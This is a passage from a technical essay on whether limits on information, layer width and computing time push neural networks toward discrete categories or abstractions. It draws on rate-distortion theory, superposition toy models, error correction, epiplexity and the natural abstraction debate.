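where q(z) is how often the code uses z overall. If it uses two values, −a and a, equally often, the probability of the upper one under squared error is 1/(1 + e^(−4βax)). This rises smoothly with x. So the theorem supports discreteness in the statistical sense, with separate clusters of activations, while the chance of landing in each cluster still varies by degrees with the input.

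In the heating network, suppose the temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between −20 and 40 °C. Sorting it into cold and warm, and estimating it as −5 or 25 °C accordingly, uses one bit and gives a typical error of 8.7 degrees. Alternatively, the neuron could pass on the temperature with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 degrees, and the later layers could move the result a quarter of the way towards the average of 10 °C. This gives the same typical error and carries slightly less information, about 0.97 bits. A lower bound, also due to Shannon, shows that no one-bit code can get the error below 7.3 degrees. The best code does have finitely many values, but its typical error is at most 1.4 degrees smaller than the noisy code's.

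### Whether randomness is free

The noisy scale does so well because a limit on mutual information puts no price on randomness. This is clear from the identity

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

The entropy H(Z) is the average number of bits needed to write down Z, and H(Z|X) is the average number still needed by someone who already knows X. Noise adds to both, so it can cancel out of their difference, which is the mutual information. A deterministic code has H(Z|X) = 0, so its mutual information equals its entropy.

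If the limit applies to H(Z) instead, any finite limit forces Z to take discrete values, because a continuous Z needs infinitely many digits and so has infinite entropy. This is true for every source, even the Gaussian, whose best code under the other limit was continuous. Random assignment also wastes entropy that could have been used to describe the input.

Strouse and Schwab studied this difference in a version of the information bottleneck. The original information bottleneck applies when only part of the input matters, because the task is to predict some other variable Y. It chooses Z to minimise

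I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y),

which trades the bits kept about the input against the bits kept about what must be predicted. Two inputs that lead to the same prediction can share a code at no cost, so the method produces abstraction in the sense of leaving out irrelevant detail. It needn't produce discreteness. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best Z is again a noisy linear scale. Strouse and Schwab's deterministic information bottleneck replaces I(X;Z) with H(Z), and its best codes assign each input to exactly one value.

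Whether a network faces a limit on mutual information or on entropy depends on the source of the limit. Noise in the neurons limits mutual information, and the randomness it adds doesn't count toward that limit, since the noise is there anyway. An entropy limit arises when the code has to be stored or transmitted as symbols. For example, if one language model sends another a written summary, everything the second model learns from it has to be expressed in words from a finite vocabulary. Storing activations at 16 bits also limits entropy, but usually far too loosely to matter.

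A code without randomness also often needs only slightly more information than the best noisy code. For a smooth source at fine resolution, rounding to equal intervals takes only about a quarter of a bit more per input for the same error. If separate values helped a network in some other way, such as by making later processing easier, it would therefore lose little by using them.

### How one category splits into several

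If the penalty on information starts high and gradually falls, the best code can gain its categories one split at a time. Suppose a thermometer only ever shows −4, 4, 16 or 24 °C, for winter nights, winter days, summer nights and summer days, all equally often. When the penalty is very high, the best code carries no information and always gives the average, 10 °C. Under squared error, a code value becomes unstable and splits when the variance of the inputs assigned to it exceeds half the penalty per nat, or 1/(2β).

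The four readings together have a variance of 116, so the code first splits when the penalty on information falls to 232 squared degrees per nat. It then has a winter value and a summer value, which start close together and move towards 0 and 20 °C as the penalty falls further. The variance within each season is only 16, so the next split comes when the penalty reaches about 32. The winter and summer values then each split into a night value and a day value.

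Deterministic annealing is a clustering method based on this process. It starts with a high penalty on information and all the values in the same place, then slowly lowers the penalty and tracks the values as they separate. When inputs have many dimensions, a value first splits along the direction in which its inputs vary most. The result resembles a family tree of concepts, with broad kinds at the top and finer ones below. This is probably the most attractive feature of the argument from scarcity. But this thermometer had four separate readings to begin with. A Gaussian source with the same variance reaches the first threshold at the same penalty, but its single value immediately spreads into a continuum instead of splitting.

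Matějka and Sims give an example that lies between these two. Their target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. The centres are two standard deviations apart, so the combined distribution has one flat-topped peak. Its variance is 2, so the best code has a single value until β reaches ¼. Between ¼ and ½, their numerical solutions have two values, −a and a, which move apart as β grows and reach −1 and 1 at β = ½. The code then carries about 0.49 bits, and its message is either "high" or "low". Once β exceeds ½, the best code is continuous, with two overlapping humps around −1 and 1 that widen as β grows.

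In this example, the limit creates categories from a quantity with no gaps, but only when the limit's strictness falls within a certain range. Under looser limits, the categories become a scale again. An experiment that compared only one tight limit with one loose one could miss the categories.

In 2015, Genewein, Braun and their colleagues extended the decision-making model to two stages of processing, with a separate penalty on information for each. Gottwald and Braun generalised it to any number of stages. They found that under a wide range of limits, the best systems consist of specialised units, each handling one region of the problem, and other units that choose between them. Limits can therefore produce divisions in a second way, by dividing up the work rather than by rounding a quantity.

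The same cost can also lead an agent to ignore some of the options it is given. In *rational inattention* models with a cost on mutual information, the agent typically never considers many of the available options, according to *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets*. In Gottwald and Braun's formula, these are the options for which q(z) is zero.

### Which levels should a noisy neuron use?

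So far we have fixed the source and chosen a code to suit it. In a related problem, we fix the noise and the range of a neuron's output, and look for the activation levels that would carry the most information. The best set of levels is again usually finite.

Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in statistics in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*. They looked for the prior, the probabilities assigned to a parameter before an experiment, that would let the data reveal as much as possible about the parameter. If the experiment is a single toss of a biased coin, the best prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. The toss then conveys exactly one bit. As the number of tosses grows, the best prior also puts weight on a growing number of values in between.

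The proof is similar to the one for codes. A function measures how informative each parameter value is, and at the optimum it must reach its maximum at every value in use. With finite data this function is analytic, so it can generally reach its maximum at only finitely many points.

Quantities with an exact continuous symmetry are an exception. On a circle with the same noise everywhere, any arrangement of levels works just as well after a rotation. Mutual information is concave in the choice of levels, so a mixture of equally good arrangements is at least as good as each of them. Mixing all the rotations gives an even spread, and Mattingly and colleagues accordingly find that the best prior on a circle is constant. So for a quantity such as compass direction, an information limit alone gives no reason to prefer north, east, south and west over a continuous circle. On an interval, the ends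 break the symmetry. The two extreme levels are the easiest to tell apart, and the positions of the others depend on them.

When a model has several parameters, limited data can make the best prior ignore whole dimensions. Mattingly and colleagues consider estimating the decay rates of two radioactive isotopes from measurements at two times. When the noise is large, the best prior uses only two corners of the parameter range, where both isotopes decay immediately or neither decays. As the noise falls, new points first appear along the edge where the two rates are equal, so the model has a single rate. Points fill the interior, where the rates differ, only when the noise is low. In general, the best prior ignores directions much shorter than the noise and places many closely spaced points along the long ones. For a network, this would mean dropping some variables and recording others finely,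 which is a kind of abstraction but doesn't give a small set of categories.

How many points there are depends on L, the length of the range in units of the noise's standard deviation. A neuron with outputs between 0 and 1 and noise of 0.1 has L = 10, and its best code has five levels. Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, find that for large L the number of levels K grows as

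K ~ L^(4/3).

If L grows eightfold, K grows by a factor of 8^(4/3) = 16. Sixteen times as many levels then share a range eight times as long, so the average spacing between them, in units of the noise, halves. Better resolution therefore adds levels but makes neighbouring ones harder to tell apart, and in the limit of large L the discreteness disappears.

Abbott and Machta derive the law by treating the points as a fluid whose density can vary along the range. Evenly spaced points leave a slight ripple in the distribution of the noisy output, which reduces the information transmitted. This loss shrinks extremely fast as the points get closer, roughly as e^(−(2π/a)²) for a spacing of a. Balancing it against the loss from varying the density gives a density that rises with the cube root of the distance from an end. Adding up this density over the whole range gives the power 4/3. The derivation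 is a physics-style argument, not a rigorous proof, but their numerical solutions for Gaussian noise and for coin tosses follow the same law.

A researcher would also look for this ripple in a histogram. When the levels are two standard deviations of the noise apart, the density of the noisy output varies by only about 1.4 per cent around its average. At one standard deviation, it varies by less than one part in a hundred million. A neuron could therefore use exactly the best finite set of levels and still look continuous. Gaps are more likely to show near the ends of the range, where the levels don't crowd together however large L is. For Gaussian noise, the second level settles about 2.7 standard deviations from the end, and the third about 2.2 beyond that.

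The law applies to each long dimension separately. In a square with sides of length L, the best prior is a K × K grid of points. In a long, thin rectangle, the number of points grows as if there were only one dimension until the shorter side exceeds the noise, and then it grows faster. An experimenter who varies the noise can use these growth rates as a prediction if the range of the activations is known.

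### How much a network would gain

Even when the best code is finite, it may improve very little on a continuous one. The heating network with noise of 10 degrees over a range of 60 has L = 6. Its neuron carries 0.97 bits if it spreads its activations evenly, and about 1.27 bits if it uses three levels, one at each end and one in the middle, with the middle one used a quarter of the time. With the best possible decoder in each case, the three levels modestly reduce the typical temperature error, from about 8.4 degrees to 7.6. At L = 30, an even spread carries 2.95 bits and no arrangement can carry more than about 3.05, so training the neuron to use separate levels would add at most about 0.1 bits.

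Matějka and Sims noticed the same flatness in their computations. One numerical solution was visibly lopsided although the problem was symmetric, and correcting it improved the objective only in the seventh decimal place. An algorithm that stops when improvement becomes negligible could easily stop at a code that looks quite different from the best one, and ordinary network training is much less exact than their optimisation.

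Training is also not guaranteed to reach the best solution, unlike Genewein and Braun's algorithm. That guarantee holds for a single stage of processing, and Gottwald and Braun warn that with several stages the same kind of algorithm can end in a local optimum, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere. A deep network has many stages, and most training objectives don't penalize the use of information. Measurements are needed to find out whether training still moves networks towards the information bottleneck.

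Mutual information may also not be the right measure of how hard it is to distinguish inputs. It ignores how similar two inputs are, so by this measure telling 20 °C from 21 °C is in itself no harder than telling 20 °C from −20 °C. For real senses, the first is much harder. Hébert and Woodford propose measures that depend on how close together the states are, and argue that these accurately predict people's behaviour in perceptual experiments while mutual information does not.

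Even the idea of a fixed capacity fails some tests. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an experiment in which people saw 100 coloured balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. As the reward for a correct answer rose from 5 to 95 points, accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent. Someone with a fixed capacity would have done equally well for the small reward, since nothing else in the task competed for attention. Most of the other tasks the paper examined showed the same pattern, though judging the size of an angle did not. The paper also reports that an algorithm trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays failed the test for a fixed capacity.

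If information use is penalised rather than capped at a fixed amount, a decision-maker will gather more information when mistakes are more serious. For a neural network, the number of categories might therefore depend on how heavily the training objective penalises errors, as well as on the network's size. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019) show in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* that an investor with limited attention may keep exactly the same portfolio for long periods, even when changing it would cost nothing. An observer who saw only the trades would wrongly conclude that trading was expensive. Similarly, a researcher who finds a network's activations clustered at a few values could attribute the clustering to an information limit when the task or the shape of the neurons' nonlinear function had produced it.

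## Limits on width: packing features together and correcting errors

Superposition is the main reason to doubt premise 2, that a network with limited room discards detail. Experiments on small networks trained on artificial data show when networks use superposition. They also show that features packed together interfere with one another, which is a separate reason to expect on-off features.

### A toy model of packing

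Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to pass n features through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and to recover them on the other side. They generated the features artificially, so they knew exactly what a perfect representation would contain. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features are therefore graded, and the layer could in principle save space by coarsening them. The network has three steps:

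1. It multiplies the list of features x by a grid of weights W. The result, h = Wx, has only m numbers. Column i of W is the direction for feature i.
2. It multiplies h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. This measures how far h lies along each feature's direction.
3. It adds an adjustable number, the bias, to each of these readings and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

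The output is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is the list of biases. Training minimises the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i matters.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If W = [1, −1], the layer holds h = x₁ − x₂. The network recovers both features exactly unless both are active. For example, when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is zero, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, but when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.4, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. If each feature is independently active on 5 per cent of inputs, both are active on one input in 400. On the other 399, a single neuron represents both graded values without any loss of precision.

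Whether packing is worth the occasional failure depends on the features' relative importance and on p, the share of inputs on which each feature is active. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs that feature's average, the loss is I₂(p/3 − p²/4). If it packs both, the loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6. When the features are equally important, packing has the lower loss if p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, p has to be below 16 per cent.

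Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. When two features compete for one dimension, the network drops the extra feature, packs both into the dimension, or drops the other feature and gives the extra one the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes are fairly sharp. With five features in two dimensions, the network keeps only the two most important, at right angles, when features are always active. At 80 per cent sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, as a pentagon.

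In larger versions of the model, the feature directions also form regular shapes, including triangles and tetrahedrons, and features often jump from one arrangement to another during training. This is a kind of discreteness in the directions only, since a feature at one corner of a triangle can still take any value from 0 to 1.

When the toy model loses information, it usually loses a whole feature or the difference between two related ones. Suppose that fur and ears always appear together in photographs, in varying amounts. If the layer has room for only one feature, the network stores their sum and discards their difference. The stored feature is a little more abstract than either original, since one value covers many combinations of fur and ears, but it is still continuous.

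Width can lead to coarsening when features are active all the time. Elhage and colleagues give an example in which two such quantities, x and y, share one number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. With Z = 3, x keeps only three levels while y remains graded. The squared error on x is then a ninth of what it would be if the network always guessed the average. But Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use this method much, because the steps are hard to learn and take many neurons to produce.

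### How features share the available width

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe packing as the division of a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum includes i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets. It is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 2/3 for each of three equally long directions 120 degrees apart. The capacities can't add up to more than the width of the layer.

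At the optimum, extra capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares a dimension. Some features are so important that the rate is still above λ when they have a whole dimension, so the network gives each of them its own. Others are so unimportant that the rate never reaches λ, so the network drops them.

Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The answer depends on kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. With λ scaled to the units of importance, a feature of importance v and kurtosis k shares dimensions when

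2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ.

The network drops a feature whose importance is below this range, and gives a feature above the range its own dimension. If features are active on 5 per cent of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, k is 36. Among the features that share dimensions, the most important are then 17.5 times as important as the least important. If features are active on 60 per cent of inputs or more, k is at most 3 and the range vanishes, so the network either represents a feature fully or drops it.

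So premise 2 is most plausible for features that are common or matter little. Many of the features a language model might need, such as one for references to a particular tennis player, are extremely rare, and rare features are the easiest to pack. The toy model shows that a narrow layer needn't coarsen its features, though, as Elhage and colleagues say, it's still very unclear how much of the model carries over to large networks.

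### Why packing might favour on-off features

In the pentagon, packing can distort graded values. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the reading for each neighbour. The network can remove this interference with a negative bias and lengthen the directions so that full strength still reads as 1. If the bias is large enough to remove all the interference, a feature that is only ever 0 or 1 passes through unchanged, but a true value of 0.5 becomes 0.28 and any value below 0.31 becomes zero.

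In a wide layer, the disturbance comes from many features at once. Suppose that the layer has d dimensions and that each feature has a random direction of length 1. The dot product of two such directions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d. If k features are active at full strength, the reading for any one feature is off by the sum of about k of these overlaps. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the typical error is

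√(k/d).

For k = 20 and d = 2,000, this is 0.1.

An on-off feature can tolerate this error. Its reading is about 0 when it's absent and about 1 when it's present, so a threshold at 0.5 is five typical errors away from both. The chance of misreading a given feature is about one in 3.5 million, so a layer that stores 100,000 features makes a mistake on about one input in 35. The network can then restore each value to exactly 0 or 1 before packing the features again, so the errors don't build up from layer to layer. This works only if few enough features are active at once. With 40 active instead of 20, the same threshold produces about 20 false alarms on every input.

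A layer can't restore a graded feature this way. To correct an error of 0.05, it would have to map 0.60 and 0.65 to the same value, which would also erase a real difference of that size. So the error stays, and each later layer adds more error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the typical error after L layers is √L times the error from one layer.

Suppose the strengths of the 20 active features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The typical error from one layer is then only 0.058, because most of the features are below full strength. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a limit of about five distinguishable levels after one layer, 2.7 after four and 1.9 after nine. After 25 layers, the typical error is as large as the spread of the strengths.

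A compromise is to use several fixed levels and round to the nearest one at every layer. If each level must be five typical errors from the nearest threshold, there is room for about

1 + √(d/k)/10

levels. With 20 active features, that gives two levels at a width of 2,000 and four at 20,000. Eleven levels would need a width of 200,000.

Packing features into a limited width can therefore add noise, and repeated computation makes that noise more harmful to graded values. This is a better argument for on-off features than premise 2, because it doesn't require the network to have run out of room for information. If networks do restore noisy values to on or off, small changes to an activation should have little effect on the output, which could explain the stable regions that researchers have looked for.

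### What is proved about computing with packed features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that receive m on-off features and must compute, for every pair, whether both are active. A network could use one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this would take 499,500 neurons.

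Their construction needs far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a small random set of features and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron responds only when at least two features in its set are active. To find out whether features 3 and 6 are both active, you average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Other active features also activate a few of these neurons, but if only a few features are active at once, the average is still close to the right answer.

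The number of neurons grows only as a power of log m if each input feature arrives separately. If the features are already packed together, one theorem in the paper gives a width of about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the abstract gives m^(2/3).

The proof requires that, for a small error ε, the reading be within ε of 1 whenever the feature is present and within ε of 0 whenever it's absent. A flat boundary between the two groups of activations isn't enough, because if the groups come arbitrarily close to it, a further layer of neurons may be unable to make "both present" readable. Separate clusters therefore serve a computational purpose by letting later layers combine features. Hänni and colleagues also construct error-correcting layers that let a network imitate very deep logical circuits, provided that few features are active at every stage.

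*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit in the other direction, on how small a network can be. One of its tasks is to output m on-off features in a given order. There are m! possible orders, so a network that can be set up for any of them needs parameters that hold enough information to specify which one. For a million features, that takes about 18.5 million bits. A single square weight matrix with 4 bits per weight would need at least 2,150 rows.

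For a broad class of tasks like this, a network with n neurons can compute at most n²/log n features, up to a constant factor. Storing m features can take as few as log m neurons, so computing with packed features takes far more neurons than storing them. The limit on computing features comes from the number of bits in the parameters and applies even if the activations have unlimited precision.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this bound and removes the interference completely, so any number of these layers can be stacked. They note that an earlier single-layer method couldn't be extended this way because its errors accumulated. But the construction assumes that only a small, fixed number of features are active. If v are active, the required network size grows by a factor of about v·2^v·log m. For v = 20, v·2^v alone is about 21 million, so the guarantee has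 little practical value for the layer with 20 active features.

Some trained networks use a similar method. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on logical formulas. They found that features the network has to combine share a code, meaning they have strong weights to the same set of neurons. When the formulas became too large, the codes no longer fit, accuracy broke down, and no other method replaced them.

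Even here, Adler and colleagues found what they call soft Boolean logic, in which the variables are real numbers rather than just 0 and 1. A neuron computes ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b) with a learned threshold b, so its output is zero when xᵢ + xⱼ is below b and rises steadily as the sum increases above b.

### How graded features can survive

All of these proofs assume on-off features. They show that networks can compute with many such features in a narrow layer, but they can't show that one would turn a graded quantity into on-off features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also uses on-off inputs, in a version of the pairs task where each input and output has its own dimension and only the neurons are scarce.

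In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each between −1 and 1. An exact calculation takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so without sharing, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When each feature was active on one input in a thousand, every neuron handled many features, and the outputs were still useful approximations. This shows that a network can compute with packed graded values through one hidden layer. The experiment doesn't test what happens over many layers, where the on-off argument is strongest.

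Correcting errors in absent features also takes less computation than correcting them in present ones. In the layer with 100,000 stored features, only 20 are active, so nearly all the readings with errors belong to features that should be zero. A single ReLU with a negative bias removes most of these errors and leaves strong values graded. Flattening the strong values as well takes at least one more ReLU. The correction that uses the fewest ReLUs would therefore produce features with a gap just above zero and a continuous scale beyond it, so a feature's presence would be discrete but its strength would not.

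Transformers can also avoid much of the build-up of errors. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers can read. If layer 3 writes a temperature there, layer 30 can read it directly. That reading includes the interference present at layer 30, but it doesn't pick up a new copying error at every layer in between. Errors still compound when each layer calculates a new value from the previous layer's value, as in a long chain of arithmetic.

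The calculation also assumes random directions, which may exaggerate the interference. In the toy model, training tends to give features that often occur together directions at right angles to each other. In one case, the network had to represent two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features in each group always appeared together. It made the directions within each group nearly orthogonal, so features hardly interfered with others in their own group, though they did interfere with those in the other group.

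A network can also protect a graded quantity by spreading it over several directions. If it writes the same value along 25 directions at right angles to each other and averages the readings, random errors shrink by a factor of five. But the 25 copies disturb other features as much as 25 ordinary features would. If the network copied every feature this way, the interference would grow as fast as the signal and precision would not improve. The method therefore works only for a few quantities that need to be precise.

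Bending the scale into a curve reduces the error without making activations longer. Suppose the heating network stores temperature as an angle on a circle of radius 1, using 5 of the 6.28 radians so that the hottest and coldest readings stay apart. Interference of 0.1 along the circle then causes an error of 2 per cent of the temperature range, compared with 10 per cent on a straight scale from 0 to 1. The circle needs two directions, but its activation is never longer than 1, so it disturbs other features no more than one on-off feature does. A later layer can also push a disturbed activation back onto the circle, which removes the part of the error that points off it. The layer can't remove the part along the circle, for the same reason that it can't correct a graded value on a straight scale.

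The network could also store a temperature in several on-off features, like the digits of a binary number. Four features distinguish 16 levels, and a threshold at every layer can restore each feature to fully on or off. A researcher who examined the features one at a time would find only on-off values, although together they represent something close to a continuous scale. So even clear evidence of error correction wouldn't show that the network had sorted temperatures into a few useful categories.

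*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) examines a different source of noise, dropout, which sets a random fraction D of neurons to zero during training. A code that can carry C bits carries only about C(1 − D)^N bits after N layers of dropout if it has no redundancy, while an error-correcting code still carries about C(1 − D). With 10 per cent dropout and 20 layers, the code without redundancy keeps 12 per cent of its capacity and the error-correcting code keeps 90 per cent.

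Marshall and Kirchner found that more dropout in image networks concentrated the variation in activations along fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. It also made the representation smoother. When they showed the networks a dot moving steadily across an image, the activations changed more gradually in networks trained with more dropout. If noise generally favoured switches, you might expect long pauses and sudden jumps instead. This evidence is only indirect, because they measured random mixtures of neurons, which could hide individual switches, and because dropout erases neurons, which isn't the same as interference between packed features. But it shows that a network can become more robust to noise while its representation, by at least one measure, becomes more continuous.

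## Limits on computing time: why a cheaper model may use higher-level objects

Limits on information and width restrict what a layer can hold, while a limit on computing time restricts what a network can work out from it. Limited computing time is the most literal meaning of "bounded computation", and it leads to a different argument for abstraction. A network that doesn't have time to follow every detail may do better by learning about larger objects, such as storms instead of air molecules. This can be true even when memory is plentiful, and knowledge of the larger objects can take more memory than the rules for the details.

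### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this argument precise. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within a time limit T. Each program P gives a two-part description of the data X. The program itself takes |P| bits, and the data, coded using the program's probabilities, take log₂ 1/P(X) bits. The best program P* minimises the expected total:

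|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, which measures how much structure is worth learning within the time limit. The time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the second part, which measures how much still looks random.

The sequence 010101… has little entropy or epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can do better than to give each outcome a probability of one half. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long sequence. If it turns a 128-bit key into a million bits, the sequence has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy, and an observer with unlimited time could try every key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer whose running time is polynomial (bounded by a power of the input's length), the output of a secure generator has nearly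 maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. So a time limit doesn't always make higher-level structure worth learning, because there may be none to find.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the weights have gained. They use two methods. The one that needs less computation measures the area between the training loss curve and its final value. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the network is still learning structure. The more rigorous method trains a second network on data that the first one generates, and counts the bits needed to specify that training. The first method's estimate is usually several times larger, but the two correlate well.

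### Gliders instead of cells

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce static blocks, oscillators, and gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that move one square diagonally every four steps.

Suppose a board of 200 by 200 cells contains a single glider, and you want to know where it will be after 400 steps. Applying the rules takes 16 million cell updates. If you recognise the glider, you can divide 400 by 4 and move it 100 cells diagonally. When the board has more objects, you also need to know what happens when they collide, so the fast method needs a catalogue of patterns, speeds and collisions that is much longer than the rules. An observer with limited time gains by learning this catalogue, even though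 the rules alone would be enough for an observer with unlimited time.

Finzi and colleagues use this difference to define emergence. Two observers, one with less computing time than the other, can both predict one step by applying the rules, so they learn roughly the same amount of structure. A system is emergent if, over many steps, the observer with less time has to learn more structure than the other, and the gap keeps growing with the size of the system. They expect the Game of Life to meet this definition because larger boards contain more patterns worth recognising, but they haven't proved it.

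A glider is a good candidate for a discrete concept because changing one of its cells usually turns it into something else rather than a slightly different glider. But this follows from the rules of the game, so it would also be true for an observer with unlimited time. Even in this favourable case, the fast method combines categories with scales, because it also has to track each glider's position, which has 40,000 possible values on this board and behaves like a pair of coordinates.

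### What happened with simpler automata

Finzi and colleagues ran their experiments on elementary cellular automata, which are one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of on-off cells, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. For rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss fell quickly and the data contained little epiplexity or entropy. For rule 30, which produces apparent randomness, the transformers made no progress, so the entropy was maximal and there was almost no epiplexity. For rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns, the loss fell slowly and epiplexity was high. Any of these rules can be specified in eight bits, so the length of the rule doesn't determine how much structure is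 worth learning.

In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues used rule 54 to look for the switch from learned shortcuts to simulation. Some transformers predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly. Others first wrote out intermediate rows, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages, and these extra rows counted towards both the computing time and the description length. Only the 16-stage version, which advances four steps at a time, ever did better than direct prediction. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shortest total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, the 16-stage version became better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the network then had enough compute to simulate the rule.

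This supports the idea that a limit on computing time can make a longer, more structured model worthwhile. But below the threshold, tightening the limit reduced structure, presumably because the networks had too little computing time for many shortcuts either. Finzi and colleagues expect natural data to stay below any such threshold at realistic levels of compute, since simulating the physics behind a photograph or a news article takes far too much computation. If so, giving a language model more compute should usually increase the structure it learns, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of the argument from scarcity.

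They also suggest that the direct predictors learned gliders and the rules for their collisions. This is plausible, but they measured description length and didn't examine the activations. A network could also reduce its loss by learning smooth statistical relationships between distant cells. High epiplexity shows that the weights contain a lot of structure, but that structure may not represent objects such as gliders.

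### Cheap for which observer?

Supporters of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis make a similar argument about computation. One reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* compares three ways of reasoning. Working from the lowest level gives correct answers but takes an enormous amount of computation. Using an abstraction that doesn't match the world takes little computation but gives wrong answers. Only natural abstractions give correct answers with little computation. Supporters therefore expect nearly all highly capable systems to use them, since avoiding them would take exponentially more computation or data.

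In the post, the critic gives an example in which the useful abstractions depend on the goal. An agent moves around a board of 6 by 6 pixels and can flip each one between black and white. It scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program could have separate instructions for all 36 pixels, but a much shorter one needs only the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the board and the limits stay the same but the score instead rewards white pixels round the rim and black ones in the middle, the short program needs the categories "rim" and "middle".

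A supporter replies that the hypothesis applies to systems with fairly general capabilities, and that narrower systems use different subsets of the same natural abstractions. Another commenter points out that if both agents played on one board, each would need the other's categories to predict what the other would do. The critic also reports a suggestion that small changes in a system's goals should barely affect its abstractions, and that only exponentially different goals should change them a lot. This could make the dispute measurable, but he had not seen any work that tested it. Until someone does, the argument from limited computing time is stronger when it names a task, since a shortcut saves computation only for predicting or achieving something in particular.

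The pixel game is about program length, not running time. The version with 36 instructions is longer but needn't be slower. In the Game of Life, by contrast, saving time makes the program longer. Limits on time and on description length can therefore have opposite effects on a network.

The game also produces categories because it scores every pixel in a half by the same rule. If pixels could be any shade of grey and the score rewarded darker shades nearer the top, the short program would calculate each pixel's shade from its row number, and the abstraction would be a scale rather than a set of categories.

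*Compression-Driven Abstraction Under Limited Inference* explains human learning by combining description length with a penalty for the computation that inference requires. It predicts that people will suddenly adopt a rule, a chunk or a symmetry once they have enough experience. For example, a rule that takes 200 bits to store and saves two bits per example starts to shorten the total description after 100 examples. But the rule can still describe a continuous quantity, as the straight line that sets the heating valve does.

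### Breaking a calculation into small steps

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, gives another reason to expect intermediate concepts. He argues that any function a computer can calculate in polynomial time breaks down into small functions that pass intermediate results to one another, each with at most a fixed number k of inputs. He calls this property compositional sparsity. This is because a computer program can be unfolded into a circuit of logic gates, each with only a few inputs. For example, a chain of 999 two-input gates can determine whether a string of 1,000 bits has an odd number of ones by updating a running answer, while a table listing the answer for every string would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

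The savings for smooth functions are similar. A general method for approximating a function of n variables to within an error ε needs a number of parameters that grows as

ε^(−n/s),

where s measures how smooth the function is. With 1,000 variables, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, that is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters. If the function is built from pieces with two inputs each, n in the exponent becomes 2, giving about 100 parameters for each piece, apart from constant factors.

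The intermediate results can be continuous, though. To average the temperatures of fifty rooms, you can add two numbers at a time and divide the total by 50, and every subtotal is a continuous quantity. Intermediate results also don't have to be useful concepts. A carried digit in long multiplication has little meaning outside the calculation.

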